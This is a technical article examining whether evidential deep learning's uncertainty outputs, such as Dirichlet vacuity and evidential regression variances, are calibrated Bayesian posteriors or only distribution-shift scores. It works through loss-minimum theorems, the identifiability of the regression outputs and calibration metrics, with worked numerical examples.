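# Is Evidential Uncertainty a Calibrated Posterior or a Distribution-Shift Detector? The Evidence and the Consequences for Thresholds

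## What an evidential network outputs, and two ways to read it

An evidential network is a neural network that outputs, in a single run, the parameters of a distribution over possible predictions. An evidential image classifier returns class probabilities, as an ordinary one does, but also returns an amount of evidence for them. A small amount should indicate that the prediction is unreliable. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced the method for classification. *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) extended it to networks that predict a continuous quantity, such as the distance to an object in a photograph.

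Researchers use the same formulas but disagree about what the amount of evidence measures. Some treat it as Bayesian uncertainty, a measure of how well the training data determine the prediction for a given input. Others treat it as a score that can only rank inputs by how much they differ from the training data.

### From an input to a Dirichlet distribution

The last layer of a standard classifier, the softmax, turns one raw score per class into probabilities that sum to one. Adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the softmax discards the overall level of the scores. Sensoy and colleagues replaced it with a function that returns a non-negative number for each of the K classes, and called these numbers evidence. This is a technical term, since the network doesn't count anything but computes the evidence eₖ for class k from the input, like any other output. They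 used the ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, while *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty-aware machine learning, uses the exponential.

Adding one to the evidence eₖ for each class gives the parameters αₖ = eₖ + 1 of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over class-probability vectors. With three classes, each vector is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent one class. With no evidence, the parameters are (1, 1, 1) and the distribution is uniform over the triangle. Large parameters concentrate it around one point.

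The quantities that users work with follow from the parameters and their sum S:

- predicted probability of class k: αₖ / S
- total evidence: S − K
- vacuity: K / S

Vacuity is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates. Here are four possible outputs of a three-class network, with the standard deviation of the class 1 probability under each Dirichlet distribution.

| Parameters | Prediction | Total evidence | Vacuity | Standard deviation, class 1 |
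|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| (9, 2, 1) | (0.75, 0.17, 0.08) | 9 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| (90, 20, 10) | (0.75, 0.17, 0.08) | 117 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| (40, 40, 40) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 117 | 0.025 | 0.04 |

The outputs (9, 2, 1) and (90, 20, 10) give the same predicted probabilities, so any score that depends only on those probabilities is the same for both. Entropy, the usual measure of how evenly a prediction spreads over the classes, is one such score, whereas the vacuities of the two outputs differ by a factor of ten.

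The outputs (1, 1, 1) and (40, 40, 40) also give the same prediction, but they represent different kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome, so more data do not reduce it. For example, a smudged digit halfway between a 0 and a 6 stays ambiguous however many digits the network has trained on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data should reduce. An output of (40, 40, 40) represents a familiar input that could belong to any class, while (1, 1, 1) represents an input for which the network has no evidence. A softmax classifier would return three equal probabilities in both cases.

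Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) demonstrate the distinction in their survey *Prior and Posterior Networks*, using a dataset of petal measurements from three species of iris. They trained an evidential network of the 2018 type and compared it with two older methods at three hand-picked points. At a point where two species overlap, the evidential network concentrated its distribution between those two species. At a point far from all three clusters, its distribution was almost flat, while the older methods still favoured two of the species. The test is easy, with only three points and two visible dimensions, but it shows the behaviour the designers wanted.

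The formula K/S comes from subjective logic, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes as an extension of probabilistic logic with an explicit share for "I don't know". For the output (9, 2, 1), the belief in each class is its evidence divided by S, which gives 0.67, 0.08 and 0. The remaining 0.25 is the vacuity. Dividing the vacuity equally among the three classes and adding it to the beliefs recovers the prediction (0.75, 0.17, 0.08). This arithmetic works for any nonnegative evidence values, so it doesn't show that the evidence is related to how much data the network saw.

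Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, found no consensus in the literature on how to quantify epistemic uncertainty from these outputs. For classifiers, the main alternative to vacuity is mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions that the Dirichlet distribution covers. In natural-log units, it is about 0.073 for (9, 2, 1) and 0.008 for (90, 20, 10), so in this example it falls by roughly the same factor as vacuity. Switching measures does not settle the dispute about what the uncertainty means, because all the measures are computed from the same parameters.

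### The regression version, and a clash of symbols

For a continuous target, Amini and colleagues assume that each observation comes from a Gaussian distribution whose mean and variance are both unknown. The network has four outputs, a predicted mean m (γ in their notation) and three further numbers ν, α and β. Together these define a distribution over the unknown mean and variance, the normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which does the job that the Dirichlet distribution does in classification. The aleatoric part is the expected noise variance, β/(α−1). The epistemic part is the variance of the unknown mean:

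epistemic variance = β / (ν(α−1))

With ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 8, the noise variance is 4 and the epistemic variance is 1. If ν rises to 40, the noise variance stays at 4 but the epistemic variance drops to 0.1. The epistemic variance is the noise variance divided by ν, just as the variance of an average is the noise variance divided by the number of observations. Amini and colleagues therefore interpret ν as a number of "virtual observations" behind the predicted mean.

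Much of the work on classifiers uses ν for something else. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) and *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi, 2026) use it for the target strength, the total evidence that the loss trains the model to output on training data. For the common log losses, it equals 1/λ, where λ is the regularization weight, which scales the loss term that pulls the output back towards the no-evidence state. The developer fixes the target strength before training, whereas the ν of evidential regression is an output that changes with every input. *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (2021) writes κ for the regression output, which avoids the clash.

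### What one forward pass saves

The older methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty all require several predictions for each input. A deep ensemble trains several networks separately and uses the disagreement among their predictions as the measure of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times on the same input, switching off a random subset of its units each time. Both methods multiply the computation needed for each prediction, and an ensemble also multiplies the training.

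An evidential network needs only one run per prediction. On nine standard regression datasets, Amini and colleagues measured 0.8 to 1.2 milliseconds for theirs, against 2.9 to 3.8 milliseconds for dropout and ensembles with five samples each, even though they ran the five samples in parallel. Their method also needs no examples of out-of-distribution data during training. This is a considerable advantage for a system that must judge every camera frame as it arrives.

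An ensemble's uncertainty comes from disagreement among its members, which are different fits to the same data. An evidential network has only one set of weights, and its uncertainty is whatever its output layer learned to produce. Ulmer and colleagues point out that a single set of weights rules out epistemic uncertainty in the older sense of doubt about which weights are right. They report that Malinin and Gales, who built a closely related type of network, called the remaining spread "distributional uncertainty", meaning uncertainty that arises from a mismatch between training and test data. That term already comes close to describing the spread as a distribution-shift detector.

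### The posterior reading

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a distribution over an unknown quantity before any data, and updates it on the data by Bayes' rule to get the posterior. When the prior is a Dirichlet distribution, the update adds label counts to its parameters. For example, the unknown quantity might be the set of class probabilities for one particular input. If the prior is flat, with parameters (1, 1, 1), and we observe eight labels of class 1 and one of class 2 for that input, the posterior has parameters (9, 2, 1).

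On the posterior reading, the network's output is, at least approximately, the posterior over the input's true class probabilities given the training set. Total evidence of 9 then means that the training data provide as much information about this input as nine labelled copies of it would. The training set will rarely contain even one copy of a new photograph, so the count must be virtual, pooled from similar inputs. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) describes a "virtual training set" whose size need not be a whole number.

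The first papers on evidential networks already described the output as a posterior. Sensoy and colleagues wrote that they "directly model a Dirichlet posterior", and Amini and colleagues set out to estimate a posterior over the mean and variance. Recent papers still read it this way. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) treats the prediction as the mean of a Bayesian posterior predictive distribution, and *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) derives the evidence as a count-adding update.

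According to Carlotti and colleagues, epistemic uncertainty with this meaning should vanish as the training set grows and be higher in regions where training inputs are sparse. The amount of uncertainty should also be correct, which is a matter of calibration. Calibration ordinarily means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies: among all inputs to which a network gives a 75% chance of class 1, about 75% should turn out to be class 1. But ordinary calibration cannot check the evidence, because (9, 2, 1) and (90, 20, 10) both give class 1 a 75% chance. They differ in how far the true probability may lie from 75%, typically about 0.12 for the first and 0.04 for the second. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) introduces epistemic calibration to assess whether a distribution over predictions can be trusted as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. If the distribution is a correct posterior,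 the squared distance between the predicted and the true probability, averaged over many inputs, equals the average variance given by the network.

### The detector reading

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, such as a handwritten letter given to a digit classifier, comes from a different distribution than the training data, while an in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same one. On the detector reading, a higher vacuity for input A than for input B means only that A is less like the training data than B is. Doubling or squaring every vacuity would lose no information because it would preserve their order. Whether a vacuity of 0.25 is high or low depends on the values that the same network gives to ID inputs.

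One reason to stop at this weaker claim is that the successful applications need nothing stronger. Jürgens and colleagues observe that evidential networks earned their reputation on tasks that use only the order of the scores, such as OOD detection and active learning (choosing which examples to label next). Shen and colleagues go further and conclude that most evidential classifiers are better understood as energy-based OOD detectors, partly because a setting that the developer chooses determines the total evidence.

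The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random OOD input above a random ID one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on order, so it suits the detector reading well. But it can mislead when the score is vacuity and the ID and OOD sets have different numbers of classes, because the number of classes is vacuity's numerator. McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, fine-tuned language models to answer multiple-choice questions and compared ID and OOD sets whose number of classes differed by one. That difference alone changed the AUROC of a standard evidential model by as much as 0.346, with no change in the model's predictions.

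In the founding experiments, Sensoy and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, tested it on letters, and found its predictions far less confident than those of competing methods. They compared the methods by entropy because the competitors had no vacuity to report, so the result measures how flat the predicted probabilities became on letters. Multiplying every output by ten, from (9, 2, 1) to (90, 20, 10) for example, would not have changed it. In another test, they rejected all predictions above a varying uncertainty threshold, and the accuracy of the remaining ones rose to 100% as the threshold fell. That is good evidence that uncertainty ranks mistakes above correct answers, but neither experiment tests whether the amount of uncertainty was right.

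### Observations that separate the readings

A high AUROC is not enough to distinguish between the two readings, because a genuine posterior would normally be wide for inputs unlike anything in the training set and would therefore make a decent detector too. Distinguishing them requires testing the additional claims that come with the posterior reading.

The simplest test is to retrain on more data. If a developer trains the same network again with ten times as many examples from the same source, the posterior reading predicts that total evidence for familiar inputs should grow very roughly tenfold and vacuity should fall towards zero. On the detector reading, the scores may stay the same, provided that foreign inputs still rank above familiar ones. The same difference appears with a very small training set. After fifty examples, a posterior should be wide even for typical inputs, because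 so few examples provide little information.

Synthetic data allow a more direct check because the true class probabilities are known. If the predictions differ from them by about as much as the stated spread implies, that supports the posterior reading. If the spread is wrong by a factor that changes with the developer's settings, but the uncertainty ranking remains accurate, the detector reading is the better description.

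The detector reading can fail as well. An AUROC near 0.5 on clearly unfamiliar inputs would refute it. High vacuity on familiar but ambiguous inputs, such as the digit between a 0 and a 6, would also refute it, because the score would then reflect difficulty instead of unfamiliarity. Both readings may well fail for a particular network.

A system raises an alarm, defers to a human or falls back on a safer routine when its uncertainty score exceeds a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs whose scores exceed that threshold. If the posterior reading holds, a developer can calculate the threshold from how harmful a mistake would be, and a vacuity of 0.25 will mean the same thing in any network with the same number of classes. If only the detector reading holds, the developer has to set the threshold from the scores a particular network gives to ordinary inputs, for instance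 at the value that 1% of them exceed, and that threshold can become wrong if the inputs or the network change.

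## What the training loss asks the network to report

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly the output fits a labelled example. For the most common evidential losses, we can derive the Dirichlet distribution that has the lowest average loss for a given input. This distribution correctly divides the evidence among the classes in proportion to their true probabilities. But the total amount of evidence is a constant that the developer picks before training, and the size of the training set does not affect it.

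### The loss and its minimum

For an input x with label y, call the network's Dirichlet distribution q, and let p = (p₁, …, p_K) be one of the class-probability vectors that q covers. The common loss is

loss = E_q[−log p_y] + λ × KL(q ‖ prior)

where E_q means the average over q. The first term is the expected log loss. A vector that gives the observed label a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, one that gives it 0.1 costs 2.30, and the term averages these costs over q. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they coincide. The prior is usually the flat Dirichlet distribution. Concentrating q on vectors that favour the observed label lowers the first term and raises the second, and λ sets the exchange rate between them.

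Shen and colleagues prove where the best compromise lies (their Theorem 5.1). For Dirichlet outputs, the derivation takes four steps.

1. Fix one input and let η₁, …, η_K be its true class probabilities. The average loss over the labels that this input can have is −Σ ηₖ E_q[log pₖ] + λ × KL(q ‖ prior).
2. Divide by λ, which does not move the minimum, and write ν for 1/λ. Since KL(q ‖ prior) is the average of log q(p) − log prior(p), the whole expression becomes a single average: E_q[log q(p) − log(prior(p) × p₁^(νη₁) × … × p_K^(νη_K))].
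3. A Dirichlet density is proportional to a product of powers of the pₖ, and each exponent is the parameter minus one. Multiplying the prior by pₖ^(νηₖ) therefore adds νηₖ to the parameter for class k. Up to a constant, the product inside the logarithm is the density of a Dirichlet distribution with parameters prior + νη.
4. The expression is therefore KL(q ‖ Dirichlet(prior + νη)) plus a constant that does not depend on q. It reaches its minimum when q equals that Dirichlet distribution, and nowhere else.

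With a prior of one per class, the best possible output is

αₖ = 1 + νηₖ

The true probabilities sum to one, so the total evidence is exactly ν, the target strength. Sample size appears in none of the steps.

A perfectly trained network with λ = 1/9 gives the earlier three-class output, (9, 2, 1), for any input whose true class probabilities are 8/9, 1/9 and 0, whether the training set held nine similar inputs or nine million. If the developer changes λ to 1/117, the output for the same input becomes (105, 14, 1) and the total evidence rises from 9 to 117, even though no labels were added.

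### Ten classes and three values of λ

With ten classes, the best output has a vacuity of 10/(10 + ν). A Bayesian who starts from the same flat prior and sees n labels for that input has a vacuity of 10/(10 + n). The table compares the two.

| Labels seen for the input | Bayesian | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.0099 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.0099 |
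| 1,000 | 0.0099 | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.0099 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.0099 |

Each network's vacuity matches the Bayesian value only when the sample size n equals ν. With λ = 0.001 and ten labels, it is about 50 times too low. With λ = 0.1 and 100,000 labels, it is about 5,000 times too high. So a vacuity of 0.091 on a familiar input reflects the developer's choice of λ = 0.01, not the number of labels.

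The choice of λ also affects the predicted class probabilities. The predicted probability of class k is (1 + νηₖ)/(10 + ν), so a class with a true probability of 0.9 gets 0.50 when λ = 0.1, 0.83 when λ = 0.01 and 0.89 when λ = 0.001. Small values of λ keep the prediction close to the true probability, which is one reason to prefer them regardless of their effect on the evidence.

The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is also wrong. Users of evidential classifiers commonly measure aleatoric uncertainty as the average entropy of the class-probability vectors under q. It should be zero for an input whose label is certain, but the formula gives 1.49, 0.43 and 0.07 for the three values of λ, out of a maximum of 2.30. Shen and colleagues point out that a measure of noise in the data should not depend on a training setting.

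### Why extra labels do not add up

It may seem strange that a loss with a Bayesian-looking prior term ignores the amount of data. The explanation is how often the prior enters. Suppose that a developer collects n labels for one input. Bayes' rule combines n likelihood terms with a single prior, and the posterior is the distribution q that minimises

(sum of the n expected log losses) + KL(q ‖ prior)

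As n grows, the sum grows and the one prior term matters less and less. The evidential loss adds up differently:

(sum of the n expected log losses) + n × λ × KL(q ‖ prior)

The loss includes one copy of the prior term per training example instead of one for the whole data set, so adding labels never changes the balance between the prior term and the rest of the loss. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) identified this cause in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation*.

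The two expressions agree if λ = 1/n, so one remedy is to lower λ as the data set grows. Bengs and colleagues consider this and object that someone outside the network would still control its uncertainty. In a real training set, n also differs from input to input, because some kinds of photograph are common and others rare. A single λ gives common and rare kinds the same total evidence. The developer would need a separate λ for each input, set from the number of comparable training examples, but the evidence was supposed to provide that number. Carlotti and colleagues later build a model around this idea by estimating the density of training inputs.

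The argument also holds for finite training data. Carlotti and colleagues work out the case of a network flexible enough to memorise a finite training set. For each training example, its best output puts evidence of ν on the observed label and zero on every other class. At the other extreme, if a network cannot tell a group of training inputs apart and gives them all the same output, the same derivation applies with the group's label frequencies in place of the true probabilities. These frequencies also sum to one, so the total evidence is ν whether the group contains ten examples or ten thousand.

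### How many losses the result covers

Papers on evidential classification justify their losses in different ways. The prior networks of Malinin and Gales explicitly specify a target distribution for each label. Belief Matching starts from variational inference, a method for approximating posteriors, and Posterior Networks start from a general theory of updating beliefs. Shen and colleagues show in their Theorem 4.1 that all of these losses fit one formula, a divergence between the network's output and a fixed target for each label.

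For the log losses, the target after a label of class 1 is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (1 + ν, 1, …, 1). Prior networks set ν directly, typically to 100 or 1,000. Belief Matching and Posterior Networks use λ instead, but minimising their losses is equivalent to matching this target with ν = 1/λ. Posterior Networks subtract the entropy of the output where Belief Matching adds the divergence from the prior, but with a flat prior these differ only by a constant. We can't infer from a paper's Bayesian motivation whether its evidence is a count of data, because a loss without that motivation has the same minimum.

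The original loss of Sensoy and colleagues uses squared error instead of log loss. Theorem 5.1 still applies, but the target is no longer a Dirichlet distribution. For a flat prior, its density is proportional to exp(−‖p − η‖²/λ), which is centred on the true probabilities and has a width that depends only on λ. The network can only output Dirichlet distributions, so its best output is the one closest to this target. The simple formula for vacuity no longer holds, but the best output still does not depend on the sample size.

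The result does not cover every method. The earliest prior networks used the KL divergence in the opposite direction. When an input can have several labels, that version fits one Dirichlet distribution to a mixture of several targets, which spreads the Dirichlet out and can reduce accuracy. Fisher-EDL, a variant of the squared-error method, changes the loss so that the proof no longer applies, although Shen and colleagues expect its target to be arbitrary too. Distillation methods train a single network to reproduce the spread of predictions from many networks. Their target depends on the data, so the criticism does not apply.

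### What the earlier critics proved

Shen and colleagues sharpened a criticism that Bengs and colleagues began in 2022. Bengs and colleagues set two requirements for any loss meant to produce epistemic uncertainty. First, the expected uncertainty must not rise as labels accumulate, and must fall at some point. Second, in the limit of infinite data, the output must shrink to a single point at the true probabilities. They tested the losses on the simplest problem, a coin of unknown bias, which is equivalent to a single repeated input.

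Their first theorem concerns losses without a prior term (λ = 0). The log loss and the squared error are convex, so spreading q over several probability vectors gives a loss at least as high as putting all its weight on their average. The best output is therefore a single point, whatever the sample size. After seven heads in ten tosses, for example, it would put all its weight on a 0.7 probability of heads, leaving no uncertainty about that value.

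Two further theorems cover losses with a prior term. Bengs and colleagues argued that if λ is above some bound, the output never shrinks to a point, which violates the second requirement, and that if λ is below another bound, the output is always a point, which violates the first. Shen and colleagues found that both proofs wrongly take the differential entropy of a point distribution to be 0, when it is minus infinity.

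The correction shows that the claim about small values of λ is false. A point mass is infinitely far from the flat prior in KL divergence, so even a tiny positive λ prevents the collapse. The claim about large values still holds, and Theorem 5.1 extends it to every positive λ: the output never shrinks to a point. This rules out the well-behaved range of λ that the earlier paper left possible between its two bounds.

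The simulations in the 2022 paper are poor evidence about evidential training in either direction, although they seem at first to contradict the theory. For a fair coin and λ = 0.1, the entropy of the best output falls from 7.4 bits after 10 tosses to 1.6 bits after 100,000, much as a Bayesian would expect. But for λ of 0.1 and above, the entropy depends almost entirely on the ratio of sample size to λ. For instance, 100 tosses with λ = 1 and 1,000 tosses with λ = 10 both give 8.19 bits. A loss that counts the prior once for the whole sample produces this pattern, but the loss in the theorems, which has one prior term per label, does not.

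Jürgens and colleagues extended the analysis to regression and count data, and distinguished two families of loss. One averages the probability vectors and then scores the average. The other, which includes the losses discussed so far, scores each vector and then averages the scores.

Scoring the average doesn't determine the amount of evidence. The parameters (9, 2, 1) and (90, 20, 10) have the same average, so without a prior term they have the same loss on every possible data set. Where training ends up between them depends on the arbitrary starting weights. When Jürgens and colleagues trained such a network 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, the parameters varied widely between runs. Averaging the scores instead makes the predicted distribution collapse to a point, as Bengs and colleagues had found. With this loss, the parameters in the experiment by Jürgens and colleagues were still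 growing after 15,000 passes through the data.

A prior term solves both problems for optimisation. Jürgens and colleagues show that it works like an "uncertainty budget". Minimising the loss with a given λ is equivalent to fixing the total uncertainty over the training examples at a level that λ determines, which need not match the real uncertainty.

They define "real" uncertainty using a reference distribution. This is the distribution of predictions for one input across ordinary networks, each trained on a new training set of the same size. Its spread is the uncertainty due to limited data. Their last theorem states that, for any source of data, the evidential output differs from this reference for some λ and some input. This is a weak claim because other values of λ could still match. Theorem 5.1 makes it much stronger in practice. The reference distribution normally narrows as the sample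 grows, but the evidential optimum does not change, so a λ that matched at one sample size would stop matching at the next.

### Could a better loss fix it?

All of this concerns particular losses, and a better one might still be possible. Ordinary probability forecasts have strictly proper scoring rules, which are losses that a forecaster minimises on average only by stating the true probability. Networks can learn class probabilities from labels alone because the log loss is one of these rules. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for a counterpart that would reward a forecaster for honestly stating a distribution over probabilities, and concluded that there seems to be none.

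Suppose one forecaster's belief is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (9, 2, 1) and another's is one with parameters (90, 20, 10). Both assign the same probability to each class. If the loss depends only on the reported distribution and one observed label, both expect the same loss from any given report. The same reports are therefore best for both, so no such loss can lead each forecaster to report only their own belief.

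The paper's theorems cover losses that favour overly concentrated outputs, such as a loss with too small a λ, and losses that favour overly flat ones. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that these two cases do not cover every classification loss. The argument from the two forecasters does not depend on the loss being of either kind.

Training would require a sample of probability vectors, instead of labels, to compare with the network's predicted distribution. Bengs and colleagues say that such data cannot exist even in principle, because each input has one fixed vector of true class probabilities. They infer that learning a distribution over these vectors must be Bayesian and depend on a prior.

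Shen and colleagues reply that the negative result is limited because a loss can compare the output directly with a target distribution. They are right about distillation, where the ensemble's predictions are a sample of probability vectors, although these vectors are estimates rather than the true probabilities. But the reply doesn't help ordinary evidential training, which builds the target for each example from ν and one label. The loss therefore still depends only on the output and a label, and can't distinguish the two forecasters.

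### Evidential regression has a matching problem

The regression loss of Amini and colleagues also scores the average, and its evidence is undetermined for the same reason. Here κ denotes the network's number of virtual observations. Averaging a Gaussian over its unknown mean and variance gives a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails. The main term of the loss is the negative log likelihood of the observed value under this distribution.

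The network has four outputs, but the curve has only three properties: centre, width and tail weight. The centre is m, and the tail weight depends on α. Once α is fixed, the width depends on κ and β only through β(1 + κ)/κ, so many pairs of κ and β give the same curve. Here are four such pairs for α = 3, each with β(1 + κ)/κ = 10.

| κ | β | Noise variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
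| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 40 | 9.76 | 4.88 | 0.12 |

The four rows fit any data set equally well. The data determine the sum of the two variances, which is 5 in every row, but they don't determine how much of it is noise and how much is ignorance, although the method is meant to separate the two.

The second term of the loss, λ × |y − m| × (2κ + α), has to break the tie. It penalizes evidence in proportion to the prediction error, so among outputs that fit equally well, it favours the smallest κ. Because κ must be positive, it has no smallest value, and the loss keeps improving as κ and β both approach zero. In that limit the noise variance is 0 and the epistemic variance is 5. A network trained to this limit would report all randomness in the data as epistemic uncertainty, even after a million examples.

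*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2023) argues against this loss. According to Shen and colleagues, it shows that the optimum of the loss is a degenerate distribution, which suggests that the method's practical success is an artefact of optimisation. In that case, the method works because training stops before it reaches the optimum. The penalty may explain why stopping early helps. It pushes κ down faster where |y − m| is larger, so after limited training κ could be lowest where the predictions are worst. κ would then be a useful warning signal, but its value would depend on when training stopped.

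Bengs and colleagues (2023) also note that, even if the network had found the true mean and variance, its loss would be higher for expressing certainty about them than for expressing doubt, for every observed value except one exactly at the mean. Other regression methods, such as Natural Posterior Networks, use a loss of the same form as the classification loss. They avoid the matching problem, but Theorem 5.1 applies to them, and their evidence again has a fixed target.

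### The Bayesian model behind the loss

The best argument for the posterior reading comes from Carlotti and colleagues, who prove that evidential training is a form of Bayesian inference. Their Theorem 2.9, which concerns amortized variational inference, is exact and holds for any number of training examples. Variational inference approximates a posterior with the closest member of a convenient family, such as the Dirichlet distributions. In the amortized version, one network computes the approximation for each example from its input, so no example needs a separate fit.

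The theorem refers to a specific model of the data:

- Each training example i has its own unknown vector of class probabilities pᵢ, independent of all the others and drawn from the flat prior.
- The label of example i comes from pᵢ.
- The likelihood of that label enters raised to the power ν, so that one label counts as ν identical labels.

The third assumption, known as tempering, is an accepted way to adjust the influence of the data in generalised Bayesian statistics. Under these assumptions, the exact posterior for example i is a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 1 + ν for the observed class and 1 for each of the others. Training a network to match these posteriors in KL divergence is equivalent to minimising the evidential loss with λ = 1/ν.

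So the posterior reading is true of this model, but hardly anyone would choose the model for a real classification problem. Ten thousand copies of one photograph would have ten thousand separate unknowns, each with a single label, and nothing learned about one would carry over to another. Posteriors normally narrow because many observations give information about the same unknown, which never happens in this model.

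Carlotti and colleagues show that the Bayesian model's exact posterior predictive distribution for a new example is still the prior average, which is one tenth for each of ten classes, however many labels the training data contains. A trained network predicts better than that because it computes all its outputs with one set of weights, so similar inputs get similar outputs. This sharing of information makes the network useful, but it comes from the approximation and has no counterpart in the Bayesian model, so the width of the model's posterior cannot measure how much information the network has shared.

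For example, suppose one input occurs twice in a two-class training set, once with each label, and ν = 100. The model has two posteriors, (101, 1) and (1, 101), but the network receives the same input both times and can give only one output. The best compromise is (51, 51), which gives the probability of class 1 a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A Bayesian who treated the two labels as evidence about the same unknown would have (2, 2), with a standard deviation of 0.22. The network's standard deviation is less than a quarter of that, and its output would be the same after two million labels split evenly.

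Setting ν to 1 removes the tempering, so each label counts once, but it doesn't restore calibration. With ten classes, the vacuity on training inputs would stay at 10/11, or 0.91. The predicted probability of a class that is certain to occur would be 2/11, or 0.18, which is useless for most purposes. A developer who wants sharp predictions from this loss has to count each label many times, which inflates the evidence.

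Carlotti and colleagues derive the same optimum as Shen and colleagues by a different route (their Theorem 2.15). With a flat prior, the vacuity at this optimum is K/(K + ν), even if the network predicts the true class probabilities exactly. They report that a controlled toy experiment confirmed the result. For ten classes, the formula gives a vacuity of 0.91 at ν = 1, 0.17 at ν = 50 and 0.02 at ν = 500, so a developer can obtain almost any level of uncertainty by changing ν, without changing the data.

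Letting examples with the same input share one unknown could repair the model, because their labels would then accumulate. Continuous inputs such as photographs almost never repeat exactly, so any repair for them needs a rule for which inputs are close enough to inform each other.

### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 5.1 describes the global minimum of the loss for a network that can represent any function. Real networks have limited capacity, train on finite data and often stop early. With Shen and colleagues' default of λ = 0.0001, the target for the total evidence is 10,000, but a network isn't guaranteed to reach it on every input. Two familiar photographs can therefore have different vacuities. The theorem gives no reason to think that the difference reflects how much data supports each one, but it doesn't rule this out for a particular trained network. This has to be tested experimentally,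 and in Shen and colleagues' experiments the uncertainty stayed nearly constant as the training set grew.

At the minimum of the training loss, an ambiguous familiar input gets the same vacuity as a clear one, because the total evidence is ν in both cases. A vacuity threshold would therefore not flag the smudged digit between a 0 and a 6. This fits the view that evidential uncertainty detects distribution shift.

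But the detector reading also requires unfamiliar inputs to have less evidence than familiar ones, and the loss doesn't ensure this. The loss is an average over training inputs, so it can reach its minimum whatever the network outputs for kinds of input that never occur in training. A network trained on digits could give a handwritten letter total evidence of 0, ν or 50ν, and its training loss would be the same. The actual output for the letter depends on the architecture, the starting weights and how the learned function extends beyond the training data.

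Prior networks address this gap by adding a loss term. The developer supplies out-of-distribution examples, and the term pulls the network's output on them towards the flat prior, where the total evidence is zero. A network that minimises the combined loss therefore separates familiar inputs from those examples, but its output is still undetermined for unfamiliar inputs that do not resemble them.

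## Testing whether the uncertainty is calibrated

A developer who wants to treat vacuity as a posterior quantity has to test the trained network, because it may be far from the loss minimum that the theory describes. The available tests check different properties, and many favourable results concern only the predicted class probabilities, which can be right even when the amount of evidence is badly wrong.

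### Calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The developer runs the network on labelled test examples and sorts its predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability of the predicted class. In each bin, the average confidence should match the share of correct predictions. The ECE is the average absolute gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Suppose the network makes 600 predictions with 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 400 with 60% confidence, of which 65% are right. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

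A low ECE means that the confidence is reliable on average for inputs like those in the test set. It doesn't test whether the amount of evidence is right, because the Dirichlet parameters (9, 2, 1) and (90, 20, 10) both give a confidence of 0.75 and so fall into the same bin.

The Brier score also ignores the spread of the Dirichlet distribution. It is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, where the class that occurred counts as 1 and the others as 0. If class 1 occurs, (9, 2, 1) and (90, 20, 10) both score 0.097. The training loss of Sensoy and colleagues is similar but averages the squared error over the whole Dirichlet distribution, which adds 0.031 for (9, 2, 1) and 0.003 for (90, 20, 10). It still doesn't test whether the spread is right, because the narrower of two distributions with the same mean always scores better, whether or not the training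 data justify it.

ECE can also mislead about the predictions. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, trained evidential networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They show that when the network outputs no evidence for any class on a training example, its weights don't update, so it cannot learn from that example's label. A common penalty on evidence for the wrong classes pushes more examples into this state. Their version adds a loss term that raises the evidence for the correct class when it is low.

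With a penalty weight of 1.0, the standard evidential network had an ECE of only 1.6%, but its accuracy had dropped to 34.3% because it gave almost equal probabilities to all classes for many test images. The version with the added term had an accuracy of about 70% and an ECE of 26.4%, so a developer who chose between them by ECE would pick the less accurate network.

An extreme case shows why this happens. A network that gives each of 100 equally common classes a probability of 1% is right 1% of the time, so its ECE is zero. A network that is always right but with only 60% confidence has an ECE of 0.40. The Brier score ranks the two networks correctly, with about 0.99 for the first and 0.16 for the second, because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Reporting accuracy next to the ECE also reveals the collapse.

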